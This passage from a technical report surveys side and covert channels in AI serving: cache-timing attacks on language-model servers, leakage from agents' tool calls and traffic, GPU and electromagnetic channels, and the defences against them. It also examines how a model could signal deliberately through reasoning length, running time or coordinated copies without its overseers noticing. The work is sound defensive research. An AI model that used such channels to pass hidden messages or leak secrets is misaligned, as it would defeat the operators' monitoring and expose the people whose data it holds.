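where the second factor is the error rate of the small model on text that passed the rules, and the third is the error rate of the main model on text that passed both. The conditions matter, because passages that fool one check are likely to be harder for the next. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary examples, but only about 50% accurate when the sensitive detail depended on a longer context. The strongest main models raised that to over 90%.

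SafeKV also monitors how customers use each shared passage. Popular text attracts requests from many customers, while someone testing guesses sends many requests from few accounts. When the ratio of different customers to requests stays low, the server makes the passage private again.

In tests with personal information in four languages, the attacker failed to reliably distinguish cached from uncached sensitive text in over 94% of the time windows. In multi-turn chats, full isolation slowed the first token by 50% for a large Qwen model and 118% for DeepSeek-R1, while SafeKV slowed it by 12% and 34%. SafeKV also handled 1.4 to 2.7 times as much text per second as full isolation. But the 94% is an average for 54 categories of personal data, such as names and account numbers. A confidential business plan may contain none of them, so an operator would have to add its own rules or rely on the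 language models to recognise it.

Chu and colleagues rejected delaying quick replies. To hide every reuse of cached work, the server would have to make each of those replies as slow as an uncached one, and customers would lose the benefit of caching, which can cut the time to first token by up to 73%. Yan and Zhang's Mirage avoids most of this loss by adding the delay only when someone appears to be testing guesses.

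Mirage counts how many new continuations customers have tried after the same sensitive beginning. By default, it allows one at full speed. For later ones, it delays the first token until an uncached reply would typically start, and delays all the other tokens by the same amount so that a sudden burst doesn't reveal the cache hit. The server still reuses the stored work and can process other requests during the wait. If the attempts stop, the count declines slowly, taking a little over two minutes to fall below the limit after two quick attempts.

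The guarantee depends on a number $\delta$, which measures how far the delays after cached and uncached requests still differ. It is 0 if the two sets of delays have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Once the extra delay is active, Yan and Zhang prove that each request reveals at most $\delta$ bits about whether the text was in the cache. For an observer who repeats the same request $R$ times, independently, the remaining difference is at most

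$$1 - (1-\delta)^R.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01. An observer with no other clue would guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time after one request, but possibly as much as 82% after 100. A small remaining difference therefore doesn't protect against somebody with unlimited attempts, and limiting repeated requests is as important as the delay.

The proof also assumes that Mirage identifies the beginning as sensitive and counts related attempts together, and that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the cache. Yan and Zhang had to estimate $\delta$ by trying to tell the delays apart, so a better test could find a larger value. They present Mirage as an alternative to classifying secrets, but an operator can exempt text it regards as public, so someone still has to decide what is public.

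With Mirage, three published attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time on the three models. Without it, the strongest had succeeded between 68% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Mirage increased the time to first token for public text by no more than 1.5%, while full isolation added 44% to 46% on the largest model. A legitimate first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, the same as without any defence. During an attack the same request took 418 milliseconds, so an innocent customer asking at that moment would also have to wait. A busy server completed about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with full isolation.

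### A restricted answer sent in one piece

Streaming has little benefit for a system that only answers yes or no, and Microsoft recommends that users who worry about eavesdroppers choose unstreamed replies. When a reply arrives as a single message, an observer can't measure the lengths of individual tokens or the gaps between them.

An eavesdropper could still work out the exact answer from the size of the message, because "yes" is one character longer than "no" and encryption preserves the difference. A token count in the same message can add to the leak, because 1,024 has one more digit than 987. A server can prevent both leaks by padding every reply, including error messages, to the same number of bytes, which adds little overhead when the answers are so short.

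Speculative decoding still affects the total delay. If the server generates predictable text twice as fast, as OpenAI's did in April 2024, hidden reasoning that would otherwise take 20 seconds could take only 10, with the same number of tokens. Making the model use a fixed number of tokens would therefore not make the response time constant. However, the variation also makes it harder to estimate the token count from the delay.

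Cache timing differences are easiest to detect when the model doesn't reason before answering. In Yan and Zhang's test, the difference between 150 and 418 milliseconds would make up most of the delay before a one-token answer, but it would be hard to detect in a single reply after 20 seconds of reasoning.

In the personnel example, separate caches for separate customers may not be enough, because the managers could all belong to the same customer. If each prompt begins with the employee's file and ends with the manager's question, an unusually quick answer suggests that a colleague asked about the same employee within the past few minutes, whatever the answer is. The operator could prevent this by giving each manager a separate salt, but the system would then have to process a file again when a second manager asks about it.

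Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A stored answer takes a few milliseconds to return, while a new one requires a full run of the model. The difference was 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests, and it would be almost 20 seconds with a model that reasons for 20 seconds before saying "no".

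## What do tool calls and compute use reveal?

A model that only answers questions gives an observer one reply at a time to measure. An agent also searches, opens files and fetches web pages before it answers, and many of these requests reach somebody else's system. Even if the agent's final answer is only "yes", an observer may see whether and when it calls a tool, which tools it calls, how often and in what order, and how much data it fetches.

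### Counting an agent's choices

Suppose the model in the personnel example may consult one of four other systems before it answers: payroll, leave records, training records or company policy. The designers have fixed the wording of every call, so the model can't add its own text. Its choice of system can still convey up to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Making no call is a fifth option, which raises the limit to $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits.

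If the model may make up to three calls, the number of possible sequences is

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85,$$

enough for 6.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for the answer. This figure already covers whether the model makes a call, which calls it makes, how many and in what order, so adding separate amounts for each would count the same information twice. Somebody who sees only the number of calls, from zero to three, learns at most 2 bits. Timing is extra. An observer who can tell eight delays apart could learn up to 3 more bits from each call.

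In ordinary use, a model's tool calls depend on what the task requires. If the model checks the leave records for only one employee, that employee's file probably mentions an absence. The administrator of the leave system would see that call but not a call to payroll. Someone monitoring the company's internal network might see both. A model with no tools can't influence any of these signals.

Using fixed wording for tool calls probably removes much of what they would otherwise reveal. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the records of an agent's tool calls, without the user's conversation, and had them infer facts about the user. The models succeeded 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when guessing from prior knowledge. Most of the evidence came from the calls' arguments and the tools' results. Linking records from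 several sessions revealed more. The observer here is anyone who can read the records, such as whoever keeps an agent's logs.

### What a website learns from an agent's visits

The choice of call can reveal much more when an outsider decides what the options are. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (November 2026), the observer runs a website and has planted a link to it on a page the agent reads, but can't see the user's question or the agent's traffic to other sites. The paper calls the resulting leaks "behavioral covert channels", but in this report's terms they are side channels that the observer provokes by choosing what to offer.

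The researchers first compared six observables. Their site offered an agent four references, one of which matched its task, and they tried to identify the matching one from the agent's requests. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Observable | Maximum bits | Trials with a signal | Correct when a signal appeared | Requests per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request came | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 |
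| Which page | $\log_2 k$ | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 |
| How many requests | $\log_2 k$ | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 |
| Order of requests | $\log_2 m!$ | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Delay | $\log_2 b$ | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 |
| Amount of data | $\log_2 b$ | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 |

Here $k$ is the number of pages or counts to choose from, $m$ is the number of pages the agent can visit in different orders, and $b$ is the number of delays or sizes the observer can tell apart.

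The choice of page was the most reliable signal because it follows directly from what the agent needs. If the four references are equally likely, an accuracy of 93.8% means the choice revealed at least 1.57 of the possible 2 bits. The corresponding minimum for the delay is 0.37 bits. Delays varied for reasons unrelated to the task. The amount of data seldom revealed anything because agents tended to fetch whole pages.

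Offering more options raised the theoretical maximum number of bits but made the observer's guesses less accurate. With 16 clearly different references, the maximum is 4 bits, but accuracy fell to 50%, which guarantees only about 1 bit. When the 16 references overlapped in meaning, accuracy was 13%. The researchers therefore built a system that learns about the user over several rounds of choices.

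They tested this system on two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. Each ran with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 Stack Exchange questions and 378 turns of conversation with 26 simulated users. The F1 score combines the share of the observer's conclusions that were correct with the share of the true facts it found, and has a maximum of 1.

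The system scored 0.89 for the concepts in the Stack Exchange questions, using an average of 6.5 rounds per question. That score covers only the 94% of runs in which the agent made choices the observer could interpret. For facts about the simulated users, which the system assembled over several turns, it scored 0.80. Scores depended more on the agent than on the model. Codex leaked the most, with a score of 0.97 on the Stack Exchange questions, while the other three agents scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

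The researchers also checked whether the information came from the agent's choices. In one test of Codex with GPT-5.5, the system scored 0.81 on the Stack Exchange questions. The score fell to 0.10 when they replaced the agent's choices with random ones, and a reconstruction based only on general knowledge of the subject area scored 0.13.

Four existing defences for agents lowered the scores by at most 0.03. These defences check for malicious instructions, actions that don't fit the task, or secret data in outgoing messages. The agents' requests contained no secret text, and each was plausibly related to the user's task. One of the four defences, FIDES, offers a guarantee, but it doesn't cover an agent's choice of steps.

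The researchers' own defence fetches every page that a site links to, whatever the user asked, and lets the agent choose among the stored copies. If the agent needs more pages later, the software requests them together with randomly chosen ones. This lowered both scores to 0.39. On the Stack Exchange questions, the observer still found 91% of the true concepts, but only 29% of the observer's conclusions were correct, down from 87%. The defence hides the user's interests among false ones, so an observer with other information might still pick out the true ones. The defence increased page fetches from 6.5 to 27.9 per question and the model's running time by about 30%.

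These results depend on where the observer can place links. The researchers ran the agents on a stored copy of the web and put links on about 2,600 pages that they knew the agents visited early in their searches. An observer who can't add links to such pages has to wait for agents to arrive on their own. Once an agent arrives, the model's choice of which pages to open directly affects what the observer sees.

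### What the network shows

An internet provider or a company firewall can record visits to every site, though in less detail than a website can. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that run on the user's own machine. People may choose such agents for privacy, but the agents' browsing passes over the user's own connection, while a remote agent's browsing starts from the agent provider's servers.

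Encryption hides the pages an agent visits but usually not the names of the sites. One research agent visited an average of 65 to 78 sites per request, depending on the set of test questions. A language model that had seen five examples tried to reconstruct the user's request from such a list. On a test set of 20 requests, the reconstructions scored an average of 0.77 for having the same purpose, 0.74 for calling for the same kind of source, and 0.52 for naming the same subject, where 1 is a perfect match. Jeong and colleagues describe this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts. That figure is an average rating from another language model, not the share of requests recovered. With two other agents, which left sparser traces, the score for purpose was about 0.55.

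Over a simulated week of use, the observer could infer up to 19 of a user's 32 traits. Adding decoy requests or steering the agent towards general-purpose sources reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29%. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that site names are visible on the network. Because the model selects which sites to visit, it can influence what the observer sees as directly as what a website receives.

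Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, found that tool use leaves patterns in the encrypted traffic between a user and a remote agent, even though an eavesdropper there can't see which sites the agent visits. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary. Image generation produces some text, a pause, and then a large transfer. From the timing and volume of the traffic, the researchers could tell five kinds of agent behaviour apart with 94.1% accuracy and identify which of 50 agents somebody was using with 86.7% accuracy.

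They then guessed users' occupations from the agents they chose. The correct group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, 58.9% of simulated users across all jobs, and 69.1% of 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include the correct group 25% of the time. Most of this information comes from the user's choice of agent, which the model doesn't control, but a model that decides when to use its tools can change the pattern within a session.

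When several agents work as a team, an observer can watch the traffic between the agents and the models they call. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* tested whether this traffic reveals the kind of task, using ten kinds that included bug fixing, contract analysis and bargaining. The observer identified the right kind about 86% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With all information about message sizes removed, the observer was still right 54% to 59% of the time, using the timing and order of the traffic. Padding the messages would therefore not be enough to hide the task.

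Using traffic from a single agent in the team, an observer could identify the task 66.5% of the time when the agents communicated directly with one another, and 78% of the time when they went through a central planner. An observer trained on one of these arrangements and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time. The conditions favoured the observer, who knew the ten possible tasks and could tell where each run began and ended. The researchers also recorded the traffic on the machine where the agents ran, which avoided the irregular delays of the internet. The agents' decisions about when to call a model and how much text to send directly shape this traffic.

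### Neighbours on the same processor

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and cloud companies may split a single GPU among several customers. Two programs that share a GPU can slow each other down, as programs did on Lampson's mainframe, and can use the slowdown as a covert channel.

The channel's speed depends on the hardware being shared. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) used NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets separate programs run on the same GPU cores at the same time. *NVBleed* (2025) used NVLink, the connection that carries data between GPUs. *PAGE404* (2026) used two Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions. MIG is a hardware feature that gives each customer separate cores and memory.

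| Study | What sender and receiver share | Rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Talbot, H100 | the same cores, under MPS | 44,000,000 |
| Han and Talbot, A100 | the same cores, under MPS | 27,000,000 |
| Han and Talbot, V100 | the same cores, under MPS | 20,000,000 |
| *NVBleed*, Google Cloud | a link between GPUs | 70,590 |
| *NVBleed*, DGX-1 server | a link between GPUs | 60,710 |
| *PAGE404*, two channels | one GPU, in separate partitions | about 8,500 and 8,100 |

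The channel has become faster over successive generations of NVIDIA chips, from the V100 to the A100 and H100. Han and Talbot placed a sender and a receiver on each of the H100's 132 processing units. The rate in the table is the total for the chip, or about 330,000 bits a second for each unit. Less than 1% of the bits were wrong, so the channel could still carry at least 40 million bits a second after error correction, according to Shannon's formula.

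Errors matter more to the comparison between the two NVLink results. The error rate was 4.78% on Google Cloud and 1.86% on the DGX-1. If errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally, the capacities are about 51,000 and 53,000 bits a second, so the Google Cloud channel carries slightly less information despite its higher raw rate.

All these rates require a sender and a receiver that each run their own program on the hardware. A language model confined to text can't do that, because the serving software decides which GPU instructions to run. The model can affect only the amount and kind of work that its text requires. In the earlier example, a model that varied the length of its reasoning sent about 2 bits a minute, less than a billionth of the H100 rate. An agent with permission to write and run GPU code can run its own program, so an operator should assess it as a program rather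 than as a source of text.

A neighbour can still learn something from a model that only produces text. *PAGE404* also used delays in moving data in and out of the GPU's memory to estimate how many tokens a small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, had processed. Across 20 prompts, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 tokens. The test assumed that the neighbour knew which model was running and that the model handled one request at a time. A model can influence what the neighbour observes by writing more or less, including in its hidden reasoning.

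In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) came closer than the studies of hidden reasoning to measuring what a restricted answer conceals. They gave a model the same tasks under two versions of a confidential setting in its instructions. They tried to identify which version was in use by running a neighbouring program on the same GPU partition that timed only its own work.

The two versions were the same length, and the server had processed them before the measurement began. They still changed the later computation because the model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks depends on the context, including the instructions. The serving software ran each chosen sub-network as a separate job, so the computation time depended on which ones were chosen.

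The neighbour identified the setting with 94.17% accuracy on the main set of tasks. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where the model made the same decision under both settings, so that the decision itself revealed nothing. That accuracy corresponds to roughly 0.49 bits of information about a one-bit secret, from the average of two requests.

The neighbour needed favourable conditions. It knew each task, had already measured it under both settings, and shared the partition with nobody else. Its measurements also raised the model's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might notice. Measuring less often reduced the delay to about 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. In another experiment, an observer in a separate partition detected no activity. The main measurement ended before the model wrote anything, so the model could not have influenced the result through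 its output.

### Emissions from the device

Running a model on a small computer with no network connection removes remote observers and neighbours, but the processor still gives off electromagnetic radiation. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues measured this radiation from a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, running Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They held a probe against the underside of the circuit board, at the processor. They didn't test measurements from across a room, so the study shows only what an observer that close to the device could measure.

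To choose each token, the model multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers representing the text so far by a large table covering its vocabulary. The radiation emitted during this step depends on those numbers. A program trained on recordings of this radiation for 50 health and privacy words was 97.2% accurate at identifying which word the model was generating, compared with 2% by chance. It was trained on about 1,700 recordings of each word, though 250 were enough for 89% accuracy.

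A second program estimated the 2,048 numbers themselves, so its guesses could include any of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. It identified 94.3% of the words it had trained on. For other words, the correct token was among its top 100 guesses 67% of the time but almost never among the top five. An observer would learn the general subject more often than the exact word.

Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the prompt, and recovered its keyword in 88.7% of tests. But every prompt included an instruction to repeat that keyword, so identifying the generated word was enough to recover it. The result doesn't show that radiation emitted while a model generates "yes" would reveal the personnel file the answer was based on.

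The tests also held the processor at a fixed speed and used an electrical signal from the computer to mark when each calculation began. An attacker would have neither advantage and would have to find the start of each calculation in the recording. GPUs may be harder to read because they run faster and do more work in parallel. Shielding the device or randomising the order of its calculations should weaken the signal, although the researchers didn't test either defence.

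A model that can only output text still affects this radiation with every token it generates. If it reasons before it answers, the hidden tokens go through the same final multiplication as the visible ones, so someone with a probe on the device might recover some of the reasoning, whereas a token count reveals only its length. The experiment didn't test whether hidden reasoning can be recovered, because its replies were only two tokens long.

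## Could a model signal on purpose, and does a slow leak matter?

Most of the measurements so far concern unintentional leaks, in which an observer drew conclusions because a model reasoned for longer on a hard question or an agent opened a page that its task required. These measurements do not by themselves show that a model could use the same observables to send a message on purpose.

Token counts, delays and tool calls demonstrably vary with what a model reads, and Lampson argued that a suitable code can overcome noise. If both points carry over to AI models, a deliberate sender could convey at least as much information as an accidental leak reveals, and possibly more.

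An observable can vary with a secret even if nobody controls it. A person's heart rate rises under stress and so reveals it, but few people could set theirs to exactly 80 beats a minute. Similarly, a token count that rises with difficulty doesn't show that the model can control the count.

### What a deliberate sender needs

A deliberate sender needs control of the observable, a receiver who is watching, and a convention for what the signals mean. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, studied computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy for users with different clearances. Leaking data from such a computer may take two Trojan horses, programs that a malicious user has written or smuggled in. One can access the secrets and feeds them into the channel, where the other, which lacks that access, reconstructs them from the signals. The second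 is unnecessary if a person can read the signals directly.

Proctor and Neumann also described leaks that need no Trojan horse and typically reveal how busy the system is at each level. An observer can work out by experiment what these signals mean, as Zhang and colleagues did when they learned an application's token counts by using it as ordinary customers.

The three conditions are easier to meet for an outsider who plants instructions in something an AI model reads than for a model pursuing its own aim. The outsider can choose the convention and watch for the signal, so the only doubt is whether the model can control the observable. A model pursuing its own aim would have to find a receiver who was watching and could understand the signal. Repeated contact may supply the convention. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), agents that started without a shared code developed one through experience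 with each other, although they used the content of their messages and not delays or counts.

### Control over length

Researchers have tested how well models control length by openly asking for a certain amount of text and measuring the result. Most of these tests measure visible text. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models and found that they had particular trouble with exact lengths and very long texts.

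Part of the difficulty is counting. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked small open models to summarise government reports in 100 to 400 tokens. Qwen3-8B missed the target by an average of 52 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B by 109. The models also estimated the length of their own summaries less accurately as the summaries got longer. When outside software inserted a running total after each sentence, the average error fell to 23 tokens for Qwen and 34 for Llama.

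A model can also keep count by writing countdown markers as it generates text. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports about 99% compliance with exact lengths using this method. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), three commercial models came within 7% to 12% of a requested word count on average, using about two attempts per passage.

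A model restricted to "yes" or "no" can't vary its visible length, so control over hidden reasoning matters more. The open models that researchers have tested are worse at controlling their reasoning than their replies. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six of them instructions about either the reply or the reasoning, such as a word limit or a required language. The models followed 57.3% of the instructions about replies but only 15.6% of those about reasoning. Extra training raised one model's compliance with reasoning instructions from 11% to 27%, so the weakness may partly reflect what developers have trained models to do. *ReasonIF* excluded closed models because their providers don't return the reasoning.

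*Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a test of length alone, in which the prompt asked two Qwen models to use a specified number of reasoning tokens on school mathematics problems.

| Tokens requested | Average used by Qwen3-8B | Average used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Both models overshot the smallest budget and undershot the largest, drifting towards the length the problems seemed to need. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that a budget in the prompt doesn't reliably limit reasoning.

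These results are poor for a customer who wants to control costs, but they don't rule out signalling, because a sender only needs different intentions to produce different lengths. Qwen3-8B used 70% more tokens on average when the prompt asked for 1,024 than when it asked for 256, so the request had an effect. Imprecise control would only add noise to the signal. The averages don't show how much the individual lengths overlapped, so they aren't enough to calculate the channel's capacity.

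Lampson's argument also relies on codes that spread a message over many signals. A model that keeps no memory between questions can't track its place in such a code. But it might still respond the same way each time it reads the same file, and the observer could then average out the noise.

### Control over running time

Some agents can control their running time far more precisely than the Qwen models controlled their reasoning. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents that could check a clock to work on 222 tasks for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with requested times typically a factor of four apart.

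| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the request. The gap between Fable and Astra persisted when each model ran in the other's software, so it comes mainly from the models.

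Astra usually missed the requested time by much less than the factor of four between one possible time and the next, so somebody who knew the three possible times could usually tell by timing the run which one Astra had received. That is at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits per run. Many of the short tasks used requests of 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, which average 8.75 minutes, so the rate would be about 0.003 bits a second.

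An agent can match a requested time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. A model that answers a single question normally has neither a sleep command nor a clock. In another test, agents estimated how long their finished runs had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see timestamps and other clues, and by 5.38 when the researchers removed them.

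Older models were bad at estimating how long even short replies would take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5's advance estimates were typically six times too long. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the model can't tell which machine it is running on. Denying a model access to a clock should therefore make precise timing harder, but it doesn't make token counts harder to control, because they don't depend on the machine's speed.

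All of these experiments measured how models respond to an open request, and none shows that a model would vary its running time unasked or according to a secret. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that neither stopping early nor sleeping is evidence that an agent is trying to evade a monitor. But they expect models to get better at controlling their running time, because larger models already control their reasoning better.

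A limited literature search found no public study that measures how much information a model conveys through delays or token counts on its own initiative. In the nearest result, *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) showed that instructions planted by a third party can make an agent's encrypted traffic vary with what a user writes, but left the accuracy of end-to-end recovery for future work.

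At least one current agent can produce clearly different running times when asked, which is enough for a slow channel. Nobody has publicly tested whether any model would use such a channel unprompted.

### The 1985 thresholds

A rate of 0.003 bits a second sounds negligible, and it is far below every threshold for covert channels that the US Defense Department published in 1985. The thresholds appear in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, which security specialists call the Orange Book.

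The department treated anything above 100 bits a second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. Output speed is now a poor basis for the threshold, because a 100-megabit internet connection is a million times faster than those terminals, while a stolen password is as harmful as it was in 1985.

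The department considered a channel slower than 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. Such channels were deeply embedded in the design of any computer that held several levels of secrets, and slowing them further would often have slowed the computer for legitimate users. The department set the threshold as a compromise between security and performance, and did not argue that losing 1 bit a second was harmless.

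The department also wanted administrators to be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, wherever possible. Auditing had little effect on performance and gave administrators a chance to detect a serious leak and respond. It was also the fallback for any channels faster than 1 bit a second that proved impractical to remove.

The requirements varied with a computer's security rating. As Proctor and Neumann explain, the restrictions began at class B2 but covered only storage channels there. At the next class, B3, they also covered timing channels. The highest class, A1, required formal methods for finding channels, but these tended to miss timing channels.

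A random 128-bit encryption key would leak in just over a second at 100 bits a second, in about two minutes at 1 bit a second, and in 21 minutes at the audit threshold. The model imagined earlier, which sends 2 bits a minute by varying its reasoning, would take 64 minutes and attract no attention under the 1985 guideline.

### The case against tolerating slow leaks

Proctor and Neumann thought most installations should avoid covert channels completely. They doubted that many security officers cared only about how fast secrets leaked and not about whether they leaked at all. In their view, adding noise or delay only makes a thief wait longer than a legitimate user would.

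In their first example, a channel appears to carry 1 bit a second, but noise cuts the usable information to a millionth of a bit a second. A thief who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question still gets it in less than twelve days. In their second example, a channel delivers an answer every 17 minutes, with a 75% chance of being right. The thief asks the same question repeatedly and believes the more common answer. Collecting nineteen answers takes about five hours and is enough for 99% confidence.

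Proctor and Neumann allowed exceptions. A slow leak is tolerable if the secrets expire before they get out, or if the owner can put a price on them and stealing them would cost more than they are worth. Covert channels also do no extra harm when every user already has clearance for everything on the computer.

Another exception is a computer that contains no Trojan horses. Trained reviewers would have to check every program rigorously, and the computer could have no compilers, command interpreters or similar tools that create new code. A system built on a language model would have trouble meeting these conditions. Reviewers can't read billions of learned parameters as they would read a program. The model may also follow instructions in the text it processes, which makes it resemble the interpreters Proctor and Neumann wanted to exclude.

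They rejected the argument that a channel its developers found too hard to remove must also be too hard to exploit. Modern designers still face the same trade-off. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, treats small timing and size channels as impossible to eliminate. It aims to reduce them until they are hard to exploit and operators can model and monitor what remains.

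### When the secret is short

Moskowitz and Kang showed that even a capacity of zero doesn't guarantee safety. Their example is a channel without noise that carries one bit per use but gets slower each time. The first bit takes 1 tick, the second 2 ticks, the third 4 and the fourth 8. Sending $n$ bits takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, so the capacity is

$$C_t = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{n}{2^n-1} = 0.$$

Yet the channel delivers its first 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. Ten bits take 1,023 ticks and 20 bits take more than a million, so the channel is practical for a short message but too slow for a long file. An operator could create such a channel by doubling the wait after every question. If each delay could reveal one bit and a tick were a minute, 4 bits would leak in 15 minutes.

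In Moskowitz and Kang's second, even starker example, a channel sends 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its long-run average rate is zero, so its capacity is also zero.

Their small message criterion specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time, and how accurately the message may arrive. They intended designers to tighten it for more sensitive secrets, but didn't propose particular values.

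In the personnel example, the secret may be whether an employee is under investigation, which is at most one bit. A leak matters for as long as the investigation stays secret, perhaps several months. A channel that carried a thousandth of a bit per second, far below the 1985 audit threshold, could leak that bit in under 20 minutes.

Fidelity is harder to specify. In the earlier example, a long delay raised the observer's estimated probability of an investigation from 10% to 31% without changing their best guess. For secrets like this, the criterion would have to limit how much an observation can change that probability.

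A rate threshold makes more sense for bulk data. At 1 bit a second, a one-gigabyte personnel database would take about 250 years to leak. Proctor and Neumann's objection is therefore strongest where the secret is short and stays sensitive for a long time. Many systems with restricted outputs hold such secrets.

### Many queries and many copies

A leak too small to matter in one reply can matter over many. In the invented table of delays for files A and B, an observer who saw one delay would identify the file correctly 65% of the time. After about 55 replies about the same file, the observer would be right roughly 99% of the time.

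This assumes the noise is different each time. If the server always produced the same delay for the same question, repeating the question would reveal nothing new. Repetition also can't reveal more about a file than the file contains. That limit doesn't apply to different questions about different files, so an operator who restricts each manager's questions also has to consider several managers combining their results.

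Running many copies of a model has a similar effect. The 1985 thresholds apply to each channel separately, and a copy that sends 2 bits a minute is well within them. Three thousand copies together would send 100 bits a second, the rate the Defense Department called high. Ten thousand copies leaking 1 bit a second each could send the one-gigabyte database in about nine days.

To reach those totals, the copies would have to send different parts of the data, and somebody would have to observe every copy. Copies that didn't coordinate would often send the same parts, which would make an observer more certain of a short secret but do less to transfer a large file. Coordination between runs has some precedent. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, believed to be from internal OpenAI runs, that shared information across runs. An operator therefore needs to limit not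 only each channel's rate but also the total that may leak about each secret across all queries and copies.

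## Which defences close a channel, and which only narrow it?

A defence closes a channel if it makes what an observer can measure independent of the secret, so that nothing leaks however many queries the observer sends. Any other defence only narrows the channel, leaving a residual capacity that a patient observer can use to collect information over many queries. An operator who wants to limit the total leakage about a secret therefore has to know what each defence guarantees.

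### Fixed times, rounded times and random delays

Suppose a model needs 10 seconds to answer a question about file A and 12 seconds to answer the same question about file B. The server could hold every answer until 12 seconds have passed. The delay would then be the same for both files, so an observer couldn't use it to tell which file the model had read. If the files come up equally often, this adds an average of one second per reply.

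The server could instead add a random delay of 0 to 20 seconds, with every value equally likely. Replies about file A then take 10 to 30 seconds, and replies about file B take 12 to 32. A reply that arrives before 12 seconds must concern A, and one that arrives after 30 must concern B. Only one reply in ten falls into these ranges, so a single reply usually doesn't identify the file. But after 22 replies about the same file, the observer has a 90% chance of having seen a conclusive one and, by guessing in the remaining cases, will identify the file correctly 95% of the time. The random delay adds an average of ten seconds per reply, ten times as much as the fixed time does.

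Rounding means releasing answers only at set moments. If no answer takes longer than $D$ seconds and the server releases answers every $\Delta$ seconds, an observer can see at most $D/\Delta$ different delays, which carry at most

$$\log_2 \frac{D}{\Delta}$$

bits per reply. With a maximum of 60 seconds and releases every 10 seconds, that is 2.6 bits. Doubling the step to 20 seconds removes only one bit. With a step of 60 seconds, one delay remains and rounding has become a fixed time.

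This limit holds whatever the sender does, which random delay can't guarantee, however much is added. But rounding doesn't always reduce a particular leak. With 10-second steps, the answer about file A goes out after 10 seconds and the answer about file B after 20, so a 2-second difference grows to 10 seconds.

Padding every reply to the same length closes the size channel. Padding to a multiple of a block size limits how much the channel can leak, and the random padding that several providers adopted adds noise to the observed sizes.

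Replying after a fixed time closes the timing channel only if every answer is ready by then. If 1% of answers miss the deadline by accident and an observer can see which ones, the misses reveal at most 0.08 bits per reply on average. A model that could stall on purpose might send up to one bit per reply by choosing whether to miss the deadline, and more if the server released each late answer as soon as it was ready.

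According to a technical note by Australia's DST Group, a defence research agency, Steven Lipner, who took up Lampson's problem in 1975, pointed out how hard it is to find a practical countermeasure to timing channels. The note also endorses Moskowitz and Kang's argument that nobody can fully eliminate covert channels without significant operational drawbacks. The classic designs are attempts to provide most of the protection with fewer of these drawbacks.

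### Fuzzy time

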